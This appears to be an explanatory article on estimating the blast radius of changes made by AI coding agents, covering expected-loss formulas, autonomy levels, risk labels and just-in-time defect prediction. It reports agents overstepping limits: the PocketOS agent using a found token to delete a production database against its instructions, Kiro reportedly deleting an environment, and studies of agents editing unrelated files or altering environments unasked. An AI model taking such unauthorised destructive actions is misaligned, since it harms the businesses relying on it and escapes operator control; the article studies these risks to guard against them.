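# Estimating the blast radius of an AI agent's change before it is applied

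## What is the blast radius of a change?

The blast radius of a change is the harm the change would do if it went wrong. A change here means any edit to code, configuration, data or infrastructure that alters a running system. The harm depends on how much the change reaches, how badly it damages what it reaches, how long the damage lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. Engineers who keep large online services running already used the phrase for outages. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, Sachto (2022) advised them to shrink the blast radius by avoiding global changes and releasing gradually.

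The term has gained a second use because AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools, now make many of these changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs per developer at the company rose 51% in one year, and attributes more than 80% of that rise to agents. A diff is the exact set of lines a proposed change adds and removes, submitted as one unit; many companies call it a pull request. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Someone has to decide which changes may skip that queue, which requires an estimate of what each one could break.

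### From an agent's edit to production

Meta's coding agent RACER follows a fairly typical route. An engineer assigns it a task, such as removing dead code. The agent writes the change in a sandbox isolated from live systems, runs its checks and submits a diff. Reviewers comment and the agent revises. Once a reviewer accepts the diff, it "lands", or joins the shared codebase. When Adams and colleagues wrote, about 3,000 RACER diffs landed each week, 59% of them without human revisions.

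A change goes through automated tests and a staged rollout before it reaches all users. A staged rollout applies the change to a small part of the system first, called a canary, and widens it only while health checks pass. If the canary looks unhealthy, engineers restore the previous version, which is called rolling back. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, explains that tests alone are not enough because test environments differ from production and tests rarely cover every case. In the chapter's example, a release that fails 20% of requests produces a 20% overall error rate if it is sent everywhere at once, but only 1% if it is sent to 5% of traffic. The defect is the same in both cases, so estimating the blast radius requires knowing how the change will be released as well as what is in the diff.

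Code usually goes through every release stage, while configuration, the values that control software already running, often skips some. One common example is the feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off without new code. AWS's *Implement change* recommends flags to limit risk, since a team can switch off a troublesome feature without rolling back the release. But a wrong setting can spread just as quickly. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, released software in monitored steps, starting with its own employees, but its configuration changes used to reach the entire network in seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified that gap as a common factor in two global outages. By May 2026, Cloudflare had moved most internal configuration changes to gradual rollout with automatic rollback.

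Redeploying yesterday's code does not restore yesterday's data, so the team needs a saved copy. Restoring that copy can cause further damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer then added legitimate work, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's work. A merge procedure preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

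Infrastructure means the servers, networks and access rights that everything else depends on, so a single edit there can affect many services not named in the edit. AWS's list of protective patterns includes deploying to one zone at a time, to keep a fault inside one isolated part of the system.

### Base rate, recall and precision

Most changes do no harm, so the harmful ones are hard to pick out. The base rate is the share of all changes that cause an incident, a production failure serious enough that the company formally records it. A gate is a rule that stops a change, or sends it to a reviewer, when a condition is met. Its recall is the share of all harmful changes that it catches. Its precision is the share of the changes it catches that would have done harm.

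Adams and colleagues illustrate what Meta wants from its risk model with a gate that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Add an invented base rate of 1 in 1,000 and suppose a company makes 100,000 changes. A hundred of them will cause incidents. The gate stops 10,000 changes and catches 60 of the hundred, which gives a recall of 60% and a precision of only 0.6%. Reviewers look at 9,940 harmless changes to find the 60. In general,

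precision = recall × base rate ÷ share of changes stopped

and with a small base rate the result is small even for a good gate. The gate is still informative. A change it stops is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as a change it lets through, because only 40 incidents remain among the other 90,000. What it cannot deliver is a verdict on any single diff.

These measures also count incidents without weighting them by size. A fault that degrades one product for a few customers and a worldwide outage each add one to the count, provided both were serious enough to record.

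### Reach, severity, duration and reversibility

Reach is the share of users, machines, services or data that a change can affect, either directly or through dependencies. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing whether agents notice risk, uses "scale" for the number of things an action touches directly and "system dependency" for how much else relies on the thing touched. For example, editing a company-wide email template changes one object, but everyone who uses the template depends on it.

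Severity is how bad the effect is for each user or record affected. A slow page and a lost payment may have the same reach, but the lost payment is more severe. A severe effect may also go unnoticed at first. For example, a change that opens a database to outsiders may cause no errors. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents' actions with three criteria. One of them, "privilege", is whether the action gives another party standing access or otherwise expands what someone can do.

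Duration is the time it takes to detect a problem plus the time it takes to repair it. Sachto counts every delay before a person learns of the problem as detection time, so a logging system that runs five minutes behind adds five minutes to every alert that depends on it. Repair time ends when the service works for users again, even if nobody has found the cause.

An outage on 5 December 2025 shows both parts. While preparing a security fix, engineers at Cloudflare (2025) switched off an internal testing tool that had no effect on customer traffic. The change went out at 08:47 and triggered an old bug in part of the network's software. Sites accounting for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served began returning errors. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes later, at 08:50, and full service returned 22 minutes after that, at 09:12.

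Reversibility is whether the earlier state can be restored. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: there is a complete record of the prior state, whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup satisfies at most the first condition, so it cannot undo a leak. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that undo should describe consequences as well as commands, because reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out. Reversibility is separate from severity. A refund may compensate for a wrongly charged card, but the customer still went without the money in the meantime.

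### Expected loss

Comparing two changes requires combining these components into one number. Google's engineers had a similar problem when they ranked the risks facing customers' applications. They began with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. According to Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, most risks ended up in the same cell, the choice of cell was subjective, and nobody could say whether "rare, catastrophic" should come before "frequent, minimal". So the team instead calculated an expected yearly loss by adding the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplying the sum by the number of failures a year and the percentage of users affected.

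For a single change, the probability that this change fails takes the place of the yearly frequency. Brown's formula measures time outside the service's reliability target, so it has no separate place for severity, and a general version needs one. It also needs a term for loss that no repair will end:

expected loss = (probability of failure × reach × severity × duration) + expected loss that cannot be undone

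The last term is the probability of permanent loss multiplied by its size. It is separate because a record leaked during a ten-minute outage stays disclosed permanently, so the outage's duration doesn't measure the harm.

This example compares two changes, using invented numbers. Both have a severity of 1, and neither causes permanent loss. The first is a 400-line refactor, a rewrite meant to tidy code without altering what it does. The second is a one-line feature flag that is released to all users at once.

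| | 400-line refactor | One-line flag |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 2% | 0.1% |
| Reach | 1% of users | 100% of users |
| Duration | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Expected loss, in user-share minutes | 0.002 | 0.025 |

One user-share minute equals the whole user base losing service for one minute. The refactor is 20 times as likely to fail, but the flag's failure would affect 100 times as many users and last 2.5 times as long, so the flag's expected loss is 12.5 times as large. The refactor would need a 25% chance of failure to match it. Releasing the same one-line diff to 5% of users first, and stopping there if it fails, would cut the flag's expected loss to 0.00125 user-share minutes, below the refactor's, assuming the failure still lasts 25 minutes.

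The inputs to such a sum are rough. Brown suggests aiming for estimates within an order of magnitude of the truth, and warns that concrete numbers look more precise than they are. A tenfold error in one input probably wouldn't reverse a twelvefold gap, but it could nearly close it.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors rise together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a similar formula, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by severity and by blast radius, meaning reach alone. The paper simulates a fleet of customer-service agents with illustrative parameters, in which an attack makes harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and reach wider all at once. Multiplying the three averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation was $1,775. Ordinary changes can show the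 same pattern without an attacker, because a failure that reaches more systems can also take longer to repair. Cloudflare found that during its 2025 outages, security controls kept staff from the tools they needed and some internal systems had also gone down, which slowed the repair.

Nagaraj and Lee cap the probability of an irreversible catastrophe instead of adding its expected loss to the others, so reducing other losses cannot justify exceeding the cap. This seems the safer way to treat the formula's last term when nobody can credibly estimate the loss. Recoverable changes can then be ranked by expected loss, while changes that could destroy or expose data face a separate test.

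A model that predicts failure therefore supplies only half of a blast-radius estimate. Meta's Diff Risk Score, the model behind the 10%-and-60% illustration, predicts how likely a diff is to cause a bad outcome, mainly a production incident. Only serious failures count as incidents, so the score partly accounts for severity, but it does not measure how large an incident would be. If the two changes in the table are ranked only by probability of failure, the refactor comes first, and a gate that can stop only one of them would stop the refactor when it should stop the other change.

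*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, scores the damage done by agents under attack. The score depends on the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far it spreads and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, 20% of attacks succeeded against each of two agents, but the damage differed by a factor of 89.

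### How far an agent may go alone

An estimate of blast radius can determine how much an agent may do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names its five levels after the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's role | What the role means for a change to a running system |
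|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent suggests edits on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, asking for advice and preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when blocked, or for sign-off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

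Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can be required to ask before every action, and a less capable one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. By the same reasoning, one agent could work at level 5 when it corrects a comment and at level 4 when it alters a customer database. A person or a rule then has to distinguish the two situations. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to do this at level 4, where an agent may be told to seek approval for consequential actions but have no reliable way to identify them. Asking about every action is a poor solution, because users who have to approve too much stop reading what they approve.

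The judgement can be made at two points. A planning label, such as "routine" or "needs approval", is attached to the task before the work begins. A change-time signal comes from the finished change or the exact action, just before it takes effect. The label takes little effort to assign and can keep an agent from starting at all, but whoever assigns it has to guess what the change will be. The signal is based on the real change, but it arrives when the work is done and the pressure to ship is greatest. The question is which sets an agent's autonomy more reliably.

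Cloudflare's switch-off is a fair test for both. Turning off an internal tool that no customer traffic used would have looked like a routine task to almost anyone. At the moment of release, the change itself was also about to reach every server within seconds, through a system with no gradual rollout. It triggered a bug that had been in the code, unnoticed, for years.

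## What can a task label know at planning time?

Companies sorted changes by risk long before AI agents made them. The best-known scheme comes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services, and has three types of change. A standard change is routine and low-risk, follows a documented procedure and is approved in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change, such as a fix for an outage, gets a shorter review because it has to go in quickly.

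Many companies add a risk rating, often from a questionnaire. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually works at the Royal Bank of Canada. The person requesting a change answers questions about its scope, its testing and the plan for reversing it, and a simple formula turns the answers into a category. One weakness is that requesters who understand the formula can shape their answers to get a lower rating.

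ING, a multinational bank based in the Netherlands, automates the step. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes how software there computes a score from 0 to 100, using the change ticket and an inventory of the bank's systems. Some of its rules address the probability of failure, using factors such as deployment complexity and incident history. Others address potential damage, using factors such as how easily the service can recover. A score of 60 or more means high risk, and an approval group consults the score before the change goes ahead.

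### Labels for agents

Teams can label an agent's work in much the same way. They can tag an issue, a written request for a fix or feature, as suitable for an agent or reserved for a person. They can also set controls by task type. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* allows full automation for documentation and formatting, requires a pull request with automated checks for dependency updates, and requires explicit human approval for infrastructure changes.

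The same guide includes a sample workflow that reads a risk rating from the agent's own plan. If the rating is "low", the workflow applies the plan without human approval. Because the agent rates its own changes, this workflow could have the same problem the Canadian bank had with self-reported risk.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) labels whole systems instead of single tasks. Its framework, developed at ExxonMobil, gives each deployed agent an Allowed Autonomy Level. The levels resemble the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed, but come with a procedure for choosing between them.

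| Level | The person's part | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work, calling the agent as a tool | Single, bounded tasks on request |
| A2, "instructions on" | Makes the decisions and carries them out | Analyse and recommend |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Multi-step work, if a person approves the actions, the actions are reversible, or safeguards limit the damage |
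| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits in advance | Whole workflows without step-by-step approval, including irreversible actions |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Run operations within that policy |

Reviewers first rate what the system is technically able to do, which sets the highest level it can be given. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign. One ExxonMobil system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is technically capable of A4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. Zheng and colleagues present this case and one other as illustrations, and leave for later work the question of how much reviewers' judgements vary.

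### How accurate are the labels?

The largest body of evidence comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of those that firms had classed as "major", so the label had some predictive value. But major changes accounted for only about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents. A gate that stopped all major changes and no others would have had a recall of 19% and a precision of 3.8%.

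These figures may understate how well firms spotted danger, because the label also affected how they handled the change. Major changes often went to a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes, and its questions could have prevented some failures. But the boards seem to have stopped few changes. They approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and some firms' boards had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA suggested that boards might be working as "flight control" instead of checking quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

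Other research on approval boards supports this. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, cites DORA's 2019 survey report, which found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with lower failure rates. The report also found that heavy approval slowed delivery and led to larger, less frequent releases. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no link between sending every change to a board and the rate of failed changes. These findings don't address the accuracy of labels, but they suggest that even an accurate label would prevent few incidents if it only sent a change to an external committee.

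The two banks measured accuracy more directly. At the Royal Bank of Canada, the questionnaire flagged about 20% of the changes that went on to cause major incidents. A model that Arulpragasam and colleagues trained on ticket text, past incidents and data about the affected applications flagged 63%. The comparison omits how many harmless changes the questionnaire flagged, and a stricter questionnaire would have flagged more of the changes that caused major incidents.

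The model's test set also had a far higher share of harmful changes than real work does, at 35 out of 203. On that set, its precision was 55%, and it wrongly flagged 18 of the 168 harmless changes, or about 11%. If only 1 in 1,000 changes were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.6%.

ING's test is closer to everyday conditions. Kapel and colleagues tested the bank's rule-based score on 30,000 changes from two consecutive months. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful change scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.55, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Models trained on the bank's records had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.71. Of the changes the bank's score rated as high risk, 4% caused a serious incident, compared with 2.4% of all changes over the full year.

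Both models used information about the planned change but not the diff. Existing labels are therefore weak partly because of how companies make them, and better use of the same records would improve them. In ING's best result, many harmful changes still rank below harmless ones.

A risk rating can also be wrong because it relies on irrelevant history. In July 2022 the Canadian telecoms company Rogers was working through a seven-phase network upgrade that it had first rated "High" risk. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that the company's risk algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for the sixth phase because the earlier phases had succeeded. Staff could then skip laboratory tests and senior approval. The sixth phase removed a filter that had kept excess routing data away from the central routers, which crashed within minutes, and more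 than 12 million customers lost service. The earlier phases had involved different configuration changes, so their success was poor evidence that the sixth would be safe.

### What labels are good for

A label can carry intent and business context that a diff lacks. Of the 28 inputs to the Canadian bank's model, the most influential was whether the ticket described a standard change, and the second was whether the application was a "crown jewel", one of the bank's most important systems. A one-line edit may look identical in a payment system and in a staff lunch menu, but the person who assigns the task knows which one it is for. That person also knows what is supposed to happen, and deleting a table is correct if the task was to retire it.

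Labels are also easy to produce, but their greatest advantage is that operators can use them to withhold permissions before work starts, without having to predict what the agent will do. ExxonMobil has a second system, which helps engineers interpret reports from oil and gas fields. It could operate at A3, but the company keeps it at A2 and gives it no means of acting on physical equipment. If it misreads a report, an engineer can still reject the advice. Microsoft similarly recommends that a coding agent asked to summarise recent commits should get access to the version-control tool and not to unrelated ones.

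This protection depends on the restriction holding in practice. Telling an agent not to touch production is a weaker restriction than giving it no credentials that work there.

### Predicting what the agent will touch

The main weakness of a planning label is that whoever assigns it must guess which files, credentials or systems the work will involve.

Files are the easiest of these to study because researchers can compare a prediction with the developers' actual fix. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) defines the task as ranking existing files, given the text of an issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix. The ranking therefore cannot include files that the fix will create.

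*Skip the Compressor* (2026) gives results for one ranking tool, SweRank, on 300 issues. The real fixes modified an average of 1.86 existing files. The tool's top choice was one of those files 77% of the time, but that file covered only 53% of what the fix changed. The tool's full list, about 12 files per issue, covered 72%, but roughly five out of six of the listed files did not need changing. A label based on the full list would miss part of the change and flag many files that stayed the same.

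Using agents to search the code takes more computation. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), a search led by a coordinating agent used between 0.65 and 1.12 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per issue. A label that depends on such a search no longer takes little computation to produce. Automated searches most often missed new test files and explanatory documentation. These omissions matter little for blast radius because neither kind of file normally alters a running system, though a missed configuration file would matter much more.

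All three studies compare predictions with a fix that developers had already accepted, but an agent may do more than the fix requires. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested how often coding agents overstep their tasks. Agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases, and in up to 53% of system-task cases they altered their working environment without permission, for instance by installing extra software. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an action "overeager" when it plausibly serves the goal of a harmless task but the user never authorised it, and the agent could have completed the task within its limits. Even a correct task label will not include such actions.

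People also depart from the expected method. In September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian telecoms company Optus blocked about 75% of emergency calls from several regions for almost 14 hours. Manekar and Lahiri (2025) reported in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* that two people died as a result. The official review listed the change's "no impact" rating as one of ten mistakes.

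Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a software-failure blog, criticises the review for not examining why the rating had made sense to the people who chose it. One possible reason, based on details in the review, is that the rating suited the upgrade as engineers had done it before. They had done six earlier upgrades of this type without first taking the firewall out of service. This time an engineer took it out of service as a precaution but did not divert the traffic, and emergency calls did not reroute by themselves.

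### PocketOS and Kiro

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, drawing partly on an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, but that volume held production data.

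The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. According to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one command directly to Railway that deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The episode took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore himself was three months old.

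Crane blamed Railway for issuing tokens that could not be limited to one purpose. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that the company did offer narrower tokens, but conceded that the process of creating one had not made the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions sent this way can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made through its website already could be.

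Almost anyone would have labelled this task "routine, staging only", and that would have described the assignment correctly. The danger came from a credential that nobody connected with the task. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but they did not stop the deletion. A label could have prevented it only by limiting what the agent could reach, for example by requiring the agent to run where no production token was available.

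A label for the whole system could have failed in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent that commits changes to a shared codebase as an example of reversible work. PocketOS's agent was also a coding agent, but it could send commands over the network.

The second case is more contested. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes. Kiro's solution was reportedly to "delete and recreate the environment".

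Amazon published a reply in which it blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

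The two accounts are compatible. An agent may have chosen a drastic repair, and a badly configured role may have allowed it. In that case the failure was in the permissions, which planning labels should handle best. But a label would have helped only if somebody had checked that the agent's actual access rights matched it.

A risk score for commits might have missed both events. The harmful act at PocketOS was a single command to an outside provider, so there was no code change to score. Kiro's reported deletion may not have left a diff either. An agent can delete an environment by editing the code that defines it, which leaves a diff, or by sending commands directly, which does not, and neither GeekWire nor Amazon describes how the deletion took place. A check on the individual command could at least have used the word "delete" and the identity of the target.

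### Labelling a change by its author

A label can also depend on who made the change. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after several outages on its shopping site, was planning to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the newspaper's account of internal documents, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors.

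Amazon published a correction saying it had introduced no such requirement. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The rule, whether or not Amazon considered it, shows the limits of labelling changes by author. Seniority is easy to look up, but AI use may be visible only if the engineer discloses it, especially when the tool gave advice and wrote no code. The rule would also treat a junior engineer's fix to a code comment like a change to the checkout page, and would let a senior engineer's AI-assisted mistake through. Senior approval might have caught the outdated advice. But Amazon also said that its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have, and the author's seniority doesn't indicate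 how far an error can spread.

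## Which features of a commit predict a defect?

Just-in-time defect prediction estimates how likely a commit is to contain a bug. A commit is a set of edits saved together in a project's history, such as a landed diff. The estimate is based on measurements a program can make once the change is finished, including how many lines it adds, how many files it touches, and who edited those files before. "Just in time" means that the estimate arrives as the developer submits the code, while they still remember the reasoning behind it.

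To build a predictor, researchers trace a project's old bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs. They label those commits "defective" and the rest "clean". They compute features of each commit, such as its size, and fit a classifier, a statistical model that relates the features to the labels. For a new commit, the classifier outputs the probability of a defect, and reviewers can start with the commits that score highest.

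### Tracing a bug back to a commit

The tracing usually relies on SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005). SZZ combines a project's version history with its bug database. It first searches for commits whose messages mention a bug number, then checks each match against the bug report, because the message "Updated copyrights to 2004" could otherwise pass for a fix to bug 2004. For each real fix, it lists the old lines that the fix changed or deleted and finds the earlier commit that last edited each one. SZZ marks those earlier commits as possible sources of the bug.

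In the paper's example, the fix for bug 42233 changed three lines of one file. Each line had last been edited by a different commit, one in February, one in May and one in June 2003. The bug was reported in April, so SZZ normally rules out the May and June commits. That leaves the February commit, which introduced a division by zero.

The example also shows how late a label can arrive. The fix came after 10 June, so for about four months the February commit would have counted as clean. A model trained that May would have used it as an example of safe code. A project's newest commits are the most similar to its next ones, but their labels are the least reliable.

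Other labels are wrong. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested SZZ on 79 fixes to Java code whose developers had named the commit responsible for the defect. Basic SZZ found 66% of the responsible commits, but only 28% of the commits it blamed were responsible. A variant that keeps only the most recent candidate commit found 47%, and 54% of the commits it blamed were responsible. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an older study by Herbold and colleagues with slightly better results for SZZ, in which about half of the blamed commits were responsible.

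SZZ makes errors because it traces lines of code instead of causes. Suppose a developer renames a function and forgets to update one place that calls it. The fix edits the call, so SZZ attributes the bug to the commit that last edited the call and misses the one that renamed the function. If a fix only adds a missing check, SZZ has no old line to trace. Kondo and colleagues cite a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13% of bug-introducing commits had no file in common with their fix.

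These errors may not be random. A large commit changes more lines that later fixes might touch, so SZZ will wrongly label it as the source of a bug more often than a small one. Part of the link between commit size and bugs could therefore come from the labelling.

Some bugs come from more than one commit. In four of the 79 cases, one commit introduced a fault that had no effect until another commit changed how the code was used. Kondo and colleagues ran tests before and after the later commit and confirmed that the code had worked until then. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage happened in the same way. To prevent it, a gate would have needed to block the switch-off that triggered the old bug. A model trained only on commits that introduced faulty code has no examples of commits that trigger an existing fault.

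Better labels are now fairly cheap. Kondo and colleagues also gave the 79 fixes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 5. It could search each project's history freely, and it usually read the list of commits before examining any code in detail. Its precision was 77% and its recall 78%, at an average cost of 17 cents per attempt. Several of its apparent mistakes were errors in the developers' labels. After the researchers corrected or removed doubtful cases, both figures rose to 94% on the remaining 67. However, most existing datasets still use SZZ, so its errors affect most published accuracy figures.

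### The fourteen features

*KG-Commit* (2026) traces the idea of scoring individual changes to a 2000 study by Mockus and Weiss of the software for the 5ESS, a telephone network switch. They estimated the probability that carrying out a modification request, which could cover many separate edits, would introduce a defect. Their inputs included the number of subsystems and files touched and the number of lines added. Requests that touched more subsystems were riskier, and those handled by more experienced programmers were safer.

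*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, published in 2013 by Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, introduced the design that most later studies start from. They collected more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects and computed 14 features, in five groups, for each change.

| Group | Features | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems, directories and files touched; entropy | The developer has more places to keep track of |
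| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files beforehand | More new code means more chances for a mistake |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Files that had bugs before tend to have more |
| History | Number of developers who have edited the files; time since the last edit; number of separate commits that last touched the files | Files that many people have edited contain more defects |
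| Experience | The author's earlier changes: all of them, weighted towards recent ones, and within the same subsystems | Authors who know the code may make fewer errors |

Researchers still use this set of features. For example, *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses it to decide how much extra fuzzing a change should get. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program many unusual inputs.

Most of the features are simple counts, but entropy takes more explaining. It measures how evenly a change is spread over the files it touches. If a change touches n files, and p₁ to pₙ are the shares of its modified lines that fall in each one, then

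H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

If a change of 40 lines is spread evenly over four files, each file's share is ¼. Since log₂ ¼ is −2, each file contributes ½ to the entropy H, for a total of 2. If all 40 lines are in one file, its share is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. Kamei and colleagues divide H by its largest possible value, log₂ n for n files, so that changes with different numbers of files can be compared on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single file, that division is undefined because log₂ 1 is 0, and the value stays at 0.

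| Modified lines in each file | H | H ÷ log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 37, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | 1 |

The middle row could be a change to one file plus a one-line adjustment in three others. It touches as many files as the change in the last row but gives a reviewer much less to keep in mind. The scaled value can't replace the file count, because an even spread scores 1 whether it covers two files or two hundred. The model therefore needs both.

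### How well they predict

Kamei and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the change is defective. They flagged a change if this probability was above 50%. Averaged over the 11 projects, the model caught 64% of defective changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were defective.

The open-source projects averaged 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were defective. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, and 1.3 of those would be defective. Its precision was nearly double the roughly 20% expected from picking changes at random. Precision in the tens of percent is possible here because ordinary bugs are much more common than incidents. In one commercial project, a telephone switching system where only about 2.5% of the changes studied were defective, the model's precision was very low.

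The features also worked differently from project to project. In the open-source projects, editing a file soon after its last edit went with a higher risk. In two of the five commercial projects it went with a lower one. More experienced authors had fewer defects in three open-source projects, but more in two others and in one commercial project. One explanation that Kamei and colleagues offer is that experienced developers get the hardest code. (What to enter as the experience of an AI agent is less clear still.)

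A model fitted to one project may therefore give misleading predictions in another, and a new project has too little history to train its own. *Studying just-in-time defect prediction using cross-project models* (Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues, 2016) reports that models trained on other projects tended to do best when the researchers selected the training data carefully.

Models also go out of date within a single project. *KG-Commit* cites a 2018 study by McIntosh and Kamei, who found that the properties of bug-introducing changes shift over time and that predictions get worse as they do. The 2013 results from Kamei and colleagues probably understate this problem. They divided each project's changes into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, so a model could learn from commits made after the ones it was tested on, which is impossible in real use. Nam and colleagues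 avoided this by training on older commits and testing on newer ones.

### Reviewing with limited time

A ranking is most useful when reviewers can't look at everything. Kamei and colleagues measured effort by the number of modified lines, and asked what share of the defective changes reviewers would find by reading only 20% of those lines. Reading changes in random order would find 20% of the defective ones. Reading them in order of their predicted probability of a defect found only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. The changes most likely to be defective were often very large, so a few of them took up the whole 20%.

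The researchers then ranked changes by predicted risk per modified line. With the same budget, reviewers would find 28% of defective changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% on average across all projects.

How reviewers rank commits affects how many defects they find. In an invented example, they have time to read 200 lines, which could be one 200-line commit with a 60% chance of containing a bug or twenty 10-line commits with a 10% chance each. If they rank commits by probability, they read the large one first and find 0.6 defective commits on average, compared with 2 if they rank by risk per line and read the twenty small ones.

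The second choice is clearly better for a team that wants to find as many bugs as possible. But it looks odd for a team deciding which of an agent's commits can skip review, because the commit most likely to be faulty goes through unread. The 35% figure measures how efficient reviewing is, so it doesn't show that the other 80% of the code is safe to ship.

Flagging the right commits also helps little if reviewers ignore the warnings. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (2013) describes a trial at Google in which Lewis and colleagues added a bug-prediction algorithm's warnings to code reviews. They could not identify any change in what developers did. The algorithm flagged whole files that had needed many recent fixes, which gives the reviewer of a single edit little to act on. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) noted that industry still made little use of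 defect prediction and attributed this to its uneven performance.

### Deep learning and the one-feature model

Line counts don't capture what the code does, so researchers turned to neural networks that take the code itself as input. DeepJIT (2019) uses the commit message and the changed code. CC2Vec (2020) builds a numerical representation of the change from the same inputs, and researchers combined it with DeepJIT.

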